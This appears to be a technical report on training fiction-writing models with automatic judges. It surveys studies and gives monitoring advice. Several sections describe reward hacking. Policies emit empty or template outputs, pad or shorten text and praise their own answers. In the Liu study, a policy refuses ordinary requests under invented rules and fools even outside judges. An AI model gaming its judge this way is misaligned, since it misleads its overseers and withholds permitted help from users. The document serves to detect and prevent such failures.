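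Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with language models that read a program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the verifier, the policy's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% when it was trained with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the best score was 70.4%, and the score fell to 65.2% by the end of training even though the verifier's rewards kept rising. That resembles the overoptimization Gao and colleagues found. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect programs. There was only one run with each verifier, so other differences between the two could have contributed to the worse result.

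Other judges failed completely once a policy learned to exploit their weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept any answer that began like a piece of reasoning. After training on its verdicts, 94% of the policy's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. Training the judges further on these tricks prevented such collapses, but a new search still found other tricks that worked on the improved judges.

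In another study in the survey, researchers gave judges eight artificial biases. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to find, so a short pilot run can miss an exploitable error.

### Why accuracy alone doesn't make a good reward

A reward model can rank every pair of drafts correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, both that score and the true quality will improve slowly. For example, two reward models could put four drafts in the same, correct order, with one scoring them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 and the other 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48. The models are equally accurate, but the second set of scores has a standard deviation about 18 times smaller,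 so it pushes the policy less strongly towards the better drafts.

The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model that clearly separates a weak model's drafts may give a stronger model's drafts almost identical scores. Group-relative training divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so in the example it would make the two sets of updates nearly equal. But dividing by a small standard deviation also enlarges random error, so a narrow spread is still a disadvantage when the judge is imperfect.

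Lv and colleagues ran one of the few experiments comparing reward models of different accuracy on open-ended questions. They trained a reward model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers, and saved versions that picked the preferred answer 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B separately with each version's scores as the reward. GPT-4o compared the resulting models on 200 questions, and three graduate students broadly confirmed its judgments.

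The policy trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 75% version by 4 points (wins minus losses) and the one trained with the 65% version by 25 points. A margin measured on 200 questions has a standard error of up to 7 points, so the 75% version could have been as good as the 85% version or much worse. The 65% version is more clearly worse, but its scores also varied much less, with a variance of 0.07 compared with 0.19 for the best version. Lv and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of the narrower spread.

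The policy mattered here too. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B failed to learn from the original reward models, and its answers shrank to a few words. It did learn when Lv and colleagues gave low-scoring answers a small bonus for containing reasoning phrases. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the same bonus cut the 65% version's deficit from 25 points to 8. The bonus helped with questions that benefit from explicit reasoning, but it may not help with stories.

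### Carrying a threshold over to writing

Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths and code, and most of it from Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Zhu and Kang say that the effect of noise in open-ended domains has yet to be tested. We therefore can't assume that a figure from these experiments, such as 20% or 30%, is the error rate a writing model would tolerate.

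One reason is that much of the improvement in the maths and code experiments was easy to obtain. The models began with scores far below what they could reach, partly because they hadn't learned the expected format or way of working. A very noisy reward can teach both. A modern policy already writes fluent stories in the right format. It still has to learn to tell a good draft from a slightly better one, and judges make most of their errors on such pairs.

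The 20% and 30% figures apply to random reversals of whole groups, whereas a fiction judge scores individual drafts wrongly and tends to favour the same features each time.

A graded score might limit the damage from such preferences. When a right-or-wrong verifier accepts any answer that contains a trigger, the policy stops learning once every answer contains it, because all answers then get the same reward. But if a judge adds two points to any draft with an obscure metaphor, the remaining differences in score can again reflect quality once every draft has one. This works only if the bonus is fixed and the scores haven't reached the top of the scale. If each further metaphor earns more, the policy will keep adding them.

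Finally, the maths and code researchers could tell when training went wrong by using correct answers or unit tests that the policy never trained on. In fiction, the judge's score may rise throughout a failed run, and a second judge may share the same bias. The only dependable check is having people read drafts from several points in training. By the earlier estimate, three expert ratings for each of 200 pairs cost about $4,500, so a developer might afford a handful of checks in a run of several hundred steps. The first should come early, because one policy in the experiment with the artificial biases began exploiting its judge after only 68 steps.

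## Training a writing model on a judge's scores

Several groups have trained writing models on automatic scores, and in two small tests readers preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's. Most of the larger gains were measured by other automatic judges, which a model can also learn to fool. In one experiment, a small model scored 89.6% on an automatically graded creative writing test by refusing tasks and praising its own refusals.

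### Four reward designs

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a pretrained model with no assistant training. Its judge was built on the same model and trained on about 10,000 pairs of Chinese texts with known human preferences. The judge reads two drafts, writes criteria for the prompt, and scores both from 0 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes a group of drafts, and one is chosen at random as the reference. Each other draft earns +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 if not. With 16 drafts, this takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

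In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to write texts that can run to 10,000 words or more. They first trained it on another 30 billion tokens, mostly from books, and then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning with three equally weighted rewards. The first checks that the text's length suits the prompt, the second is a reward model trained on human preferences between pieces of writing, and the third checks the format and penalises repetition.

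*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) combines a reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons with a checker for explicit requirements, such as a word limit. Any draft that breaks a requirement loses enough points to fall below its group's mean. Suppose three drafts score 9, 8 and 2, and the second is too long. Subtracting 4 from its score leaves 9, 4 and 2, with a mean of 5, so training makes the overlong draft less likely even though the reward model gave it an 8. *RLMR* trains four models with 8 to 72 billion parameters this way.

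*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used an off-the-shelf judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with a detailed rubric. Six criteria, including character depth and voice, add up to 100 points, and ten others, including generic language and over-explanation, subtract points. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote five stories for each prompt, and a published human story was added to each group with up to 40% of the usual weight. The run took 160 steps and cost just under $500, including about $60 for the judge. It raised the rubric score from 18.5 to 52.1. A similar run without the human stories reached 49.7, so most of the improvement came from the judge's scores. GPT-5.4 assigned these final scores, so they don't depend on the judge used in training.

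### What human readers confirmed

The automatic gains are large. On WritingBench, where a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, Writing-Zero rose from 6.89 to 8.29 and RLMR's version of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6.14 to 7.93. LongWriter-Zero scored 8.69, ahead of DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. The human results are more modest:

| Trained model | Compared with | Size of test | Result | Blind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
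| Writing-R1 | Its starting model | 166 prompts | 47 wins, 106 ties, 13 losses | Not stated |
| Writing-R1 | The same model trained with a standard reward model | 166 prompts | 28 wins, 120 ties, 18 losses | Not stated |
| RLMR | Training on the writing reward alone | 200 prompts | Won 45.5% | Not stated |
| RLMR | Fixed weights for writing and requirements | 200 prompts | Won 33.5% | Not stated |
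| POLARIS-9B | Its starting model | 60 stories in all | 67.5%, ties counted as half | Yes |
| POLARIS-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | 60 stories in all | 51.2%, ties counted as half | Yes |

Jia and colleagues trained Writing-R1 with the same judge as Writing-Zero, but started from a model that had already learned to write from examples. They report human comparisons for Writing-R1 but not for Writing-Zero. When readers compared Writing-R1 with its starting model, they called most pairs a tie, but Writing-R1's lead was too large to be chance. Its lead over the model trained with a standard reward model could easily be chance.

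RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons, but Liao and colleagues' abstract gives its win rate as 72.75%. That equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, so they apparently counted every comparison RLMR didn't win as a tie. Their human test compares training methods only with each other, so it doesn't show how much readers prefer the trained model to the original.

The blind test of POLARIS-9B is the best evidence that an off-the-shelf judge can improve a writing model. Two raters scored 60 stories one at a time, and the win rates come from those scores. The test is small, the raters agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.36), and the 95% interval for the win rate over the starting model is 55% to 80%. The comparison with Qwen3.5-27B also suggests that automatic judges overstate the gain. The human raters had no clear preference between the two models, but GPT-5.4 scored POLARIS-9B higher,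 and Gemini 3 Flash's ratings on another set of prompts imply that POLARIS-9B should win about 68% of the time.

LongWriter-Zero's results depend even more on who judges. GPT-4.1 preferred it to six other models, with win rates between 62% and 98%. Three annotators with undergraduate degrees also preferred it to both models they compared it with, but by a smaller margin because they called more ties. On another of Wu and colleagues' tests, it had a chess-style rating of 1447, compared with 457 for an older model, LongWriter-8B. Qwen2.5-72B judged that test and was also the starting point for the reward model used in training, so the judge and the reward model may share preferences.

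When Rajendhran and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare stories by 14 models and by people, LongWriter-Zero came last, just below LongWriter-8B. On a second set of prompts, it came 13th of the 14 models, one place above LongWriter-8B. Different prompts and settings could explain some of the change, but they should not have erased a lead of nearly 1,000 rating points.

### A less accurate judge trained a better model

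Jia and colleagues also compared two rewards of different accuracy. On 1,036 pairs of creative texts, their pairwise judge picked the human favourite 57.5% of the time. A standard reward model, trained on all 200,000 of the company's preference pairs, did so 64.7% of the time. These accuracies give signal factors (J) of 0.15 and 0.29, uncorrected for human error. If the errors were random, the policy should have learned about twice as fast from the reward model.

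The policy trained with the less accurate judge did better, scoring 3.84 on the company's own test of 211 prompts, compared with 2.83 for the policy trained with the reward model. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences for answers to those prompts, did the scoring. Early in training, some of the lower-scoring policy's answers had turned into gibberish. That policy still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest of any model in the comparison. A rise on WritingBench is therefore weak evidence of better writing unless someone has read the answers.

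The likely reason is that the reward model's errors were easier to exploit, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Jia and colleagues also changed the training method along with the judge, using rewards of −1 and +1 instead of scores normalised within the group. Much of Writing-Zero's gain was also easy to obtain. The starting model scored only 1.23 and a model trained just on examples scored 3.31, so reinforcement learning may mostly have taught the policy to answer properly. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn something useful from a judge that is only slightly better than guessing.

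### What the policies exploited

Models often exploited length, writing more or less depending on the reward. When Liao and colleagues trained on the writing reward model alone, answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, and accuracy on IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as word counts, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%. With the POLARIS rubric, shorter stories scored too well because the judge had fewer sentences to criticise, so Rajendhran and colleagues had to reduce the reward for stories that fell short of the requested length.

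Policies also learned to praise their own answers. In the Writing-Zero study, unnecessary explanation, such as an account of how well the response met the request, made up 22% of the average response from the policy trained with the standard reward model. The share was 10% for the model trained on examples and 4% for Writing-Zero.

Wu and colleagues noticed subtler habits in LongWriter-Zero. It often opened with stock phrases such as "Early morning", which reliably earned good scores, and added sophisticated-sounding words where they weren't needed. It also repeated passages with small changes to reach the required length, despite penalties for repetition.

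In early work on POLARIS, rewarding qualities such as voice and vivid scenes led to overwrought prose. Rajendhran and colleagues added a penalty for overwriting, but human raters still complained that the final model's language was heavy or "try hard". We would expect this from the earlier tests of judges, because naming a fault in the rubric helps only if the judge can recognise it, and judges often reward ornate phrasing that expert writers cut.

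### Rewarding a plan without a judge

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, avoided these problems by using published books instead of a judge. Their policy, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters, reads a summary of a novel so far, notes on its main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons about the story and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the starting model measures how well the plan helps it predict the chapter the author really wrote:

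improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the plan lowers it from 10 to 9.85, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward is 0 for an improvement below 0.05%, 0.5 for one of up to 1%, 0.9 for one of up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. The training data contained 1,004 chapters from 22 books published in 2024 or later.

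After training, the frozen model wrote chapters from the policy's plans. On almost all criteria, human readers preferred these chapters to ones written without trained plans. The preference was stronger for science fiction and fantasy.

This reward depends only on how much a plan helps predict the real chapter, so a policy can't raise it by appealing to a judge's preferences. But a plan for an equally good chapter that takes the story in a different direction from the author's gets little or no reward. The method also trains only the planner and leaves the prose style of the model that writes the chapter unchanged, so it doesn't help a developer whose main complaint is clichéd sentences.

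### Fooling the stronger judge too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a judge's agreement with a stronger judge predicts how well it trains a policy. The stronger judge, used in place of human raters, was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that they could consult throughout training. It scored answers to a broad mix of prompts on a scale of 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. They then used the small judges' scores to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

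The small judges did very well in static tests, which use a fixed set of answers. The table shows their agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and what happened to the policies' scores when gpt-oss-120b marked their answers.

| Judge used in training | Alpha | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
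| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.89 | Kept rising |

Nearly all the policies ended with close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. For the first three judges this was reward hacking, since the stronger judge's scores fell. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Agreement didn't predict the outcome, since two of the judges had the same alpha of 0.86 but only one trained a policy that gpt-oss-120b scored highly.

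After 700 to 1,000 training steps, a Llama-3.1-8B policy's scores from the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, began to climb quickly, but its answers weren't getting better. Liu and colleagues read about 100 of them and found that the policy consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and then praised itself for refusing. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to catch this pattern, but it still gave these answers high scores.

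The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, which Arena-Hard uses to compare a model's answers with a baseline's. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and behind only OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) among the models Liu and colleagues list. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% with a similar trick. Pairwise judges in this study matched gpt-oss-120b's choices 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it, well above any judge's agreement with people on fiction.

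A probable explanation is that the reasoning judges learned gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its standards, so an answer that fooled the small judge would also fool the large one. If so, training a small judge to imitate a better one can hide reward hacking from the model that the developer relies on to detect it.

The prompts were general requests rather than fiction, and a judge of stories might have different weaknesses. The judges' instructions also asked for harmless answers, which may have encouraged refusals. The policies that started from Qwen models didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, so the outcome also depends on the policy. Even so, a person reading a few answers would have seen the problem immediately.

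### Rubrics and checklists

Rubrics can make a judge more accurate without making it safe to train on. In the same study, rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt raised an untrained Qwen3-14B judge's alpha from 0.42 to 0.61. They raised the trained version's alpha only from 0.88 to 0.90, and policies trained on its scores still hacked the reward.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi describes a study of rubric rewards for medical and scientific answers. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of leading models, a weak medical judge had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives, for a J of 0.83. Still, among the criteria for which the policy newly gained credit, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. Once a policy has made the easy improvements, more of its remaining gains may come from the judge's mistakes.

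With a stronger judge, the share of wrong credits didn't grow in this way. But judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric must have missed or misweighted something that affected those judges' preferences, and a more accurate judge can't fix that. A fiction rubric could have the same problem, because a story can rightly earn credit for a distinctive voice, vivid settings and a clear theme and still be tiring to read.

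Another study in the survey found that incomplete rubrics did gradual harm, while reversed criteria cut the policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9. A criterion that rewards something expert writers dislike is therefore worse than a missing one. A developer could test each criterion separately on drafts that experts have ranked and drop any that favours the worse drafts.

The survey also reports that a judge using a checklist trained better policies than specialised reward models, even though the judge was less accurate on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. This may be because a single trick can earn credit on only some checklist items but can raise an overall score by any amount. Together with the Writing-Zero result, this is a good reason to use short training runs to compare rewards instead of choosing the judge with the highest accuracy.

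*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) suggests a useful way to write a rubric for stories. A language model reads an expert grader's critiques and scores, then writes a rubric meant to help a cheaper grader reproduce them. The model is instructed to aim for agreement on which drafts are better than the rest of their group, rather than on absolute scores, because group-relative training uses only how drafts compare within their group.

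### Looking for weaknesses before training

Before starting a run, a developer can estimate which of a judge's weaknesses the policy will probably exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, did this for judges of maths answers. For each type of worthless answer, such as a lone symbol, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first exploit was the type with the highest product. Picking the type the judge accepted most often would have been right in only 6 of the 12, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict the first exploit.

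For fiction, the developer can rank the overrated features described earlier in the same way. Suppose the policy writes 256 drafts per step. If 5% contain an obscure metaphor and the judge overrates 60% of those, the policy gets about eight undeserved rewards per step. If another flaw appears in only 0.1% of drafts and the judge overrates 90% of those, the policy gets an undeserved reward for it about once every four steps. The metaphors are therefore the more urgent problem, even though the judge overrates a smaller share of them.

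The maths results came from a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, which Lyu and colleagues had taught to give the worthless answers because it almost never produced them on its own. The method also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs a different exploit took over later, so a developer still has to monitor the run.

### Checking the run

**Developers should measure the judge's errors on the policy's own drafts.** Before training, they should have expert writers compare pairs of drafts that the policy wrote for the same prompt, and calculate how often the judge agrees with the experts. They should repeat both steps with new drafts after training. If agreement falls from 68% to 58%, the uncorrected J drops from 0.36 to 0.16, and the last part of the run probably taught the policy much less than the first. Such a fall is plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected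 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

The pairs that experts compare should include drafts the judge scored very differently as well as close ones. If experts see no difference between two drafts with very different scores, or prefer the lower-scored one, that is often the first sign that the writing model is exploiting the judge. The developer should also record which features the overrated drafts have, because a list of specific errors is more useful for fixing the rubric than knowing that agreement fell.

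A developer can hold out a second judge from training, preferably one from another company and with a different prompt, and have it score a sample of drafts every few steps at little cost. Rajendhran and colleagues trained with Gemini 3 Flash, scored the stories with GPT-5.4, and repeated two of their evaluations with Claude Sonnet 5. The developer shouldn't use the held-out judge to write the rubric or choose the final version, because it would then no longer be independent.

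If the training judge's scores rise while the held-out judge's fall, someone should read the drafts before the run continues. A rise in both is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had no part in Liu and colleagues' training and still gave the refusals high scores. A language model can also look for problems directly. In the study of artificial biases that Gupta and Joshi describe, an auditing model that couldn't see the judge flagged all six runs in which the policy had hacked the reward.

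**Expert writers should compare drafts blind.** For each of about 200 prompts not used in training, the writers should see one draft from the current policy and one from an earlier version, in random order and without the judge's scores. They should be allowed to declare ties, and the developer should report them, because the human tests above show how much a headline win rate can depend on how ties are counted.

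With 200 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a true preference of 60% will usually be clear but one of 53% won't be. Having three experts read each pair would cost about $4,500 by the earlier estimate. A cheaper check is for one person to read 20 drafts whenever the judge's score rises quickly. That can't measure a small improvement, but it would catch gibberish, padding and refusals.

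The comparison should also include a control, such as a second copy of the model rewarded only for finishing the story at the requested length. If experts like that copy just as much, the judge's scores for the writing added little. This control would have made the gains of LongWriter-Zero and Writing-Zero much easier to interpret.

The judge's scores won't reflect whether the policy's stories are becoming alike, so the developer has to measure variety separately. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) did this in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* by generating ten stories for each of 100 prompts and having a language model label their genre, tone, style and names. Ten stories by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the same prompt covered, on average, fewer than two of nine possible genres. The language model's labels matched human labels 90% of the time, compared with 92% between people,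 so a judge can be reliable for labelling even if its quality scores aren't.

The reward also included variety. A story had to pass basic checks, such as following the prompt and having an ending, before it could earn extra points for differing from the others in its group. On its own, this reward raised the average number of genres in ten stories only from 1.9 to about 2.3. With further training on novels and stories beforehand, the average reached 3.4, and a measure of how much the stories differed in meaning rose from 42% to 76% of the human level.

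Three human evaluators rated these stories as more varied than those from two rival training methods and at least as good, but didn't compare them with the original model's stories. Most developers need only calculate these numbers at each check and investigate if they fall. If they keep falling, the extra reward is worth trying, though it gives the policy another automatic label to exploit.

A developer should stop training when the judge's preference for the model's drafts keeps growing but the experts' preference declines. Suppose the judge prefers the drafts from step 100 to the original model's in 75% of pairs, and the experts do so in 62%. At step 200, the figures are 88% and 55%. The experts' preference seems to be fading, but with 200 pairs each time, the drop from 62% to 55% could be chance. The experts should then compare drafts from step 200 directly with drafts from step 100.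 If they choose the earlier drafts in 58% of 200 pairs, which is more than two standard errors from an even split, the developer should go back to step 100.

Before resuming training, the developer needs to find out what changed between the two versions and fix the reward, because more training on the same judge would strengthen whatever habit the experts disliked. The corrected judge also needs a new test on the latest drafts, because the policy may already have learned another way to exploit the judge that the old errors concealed.
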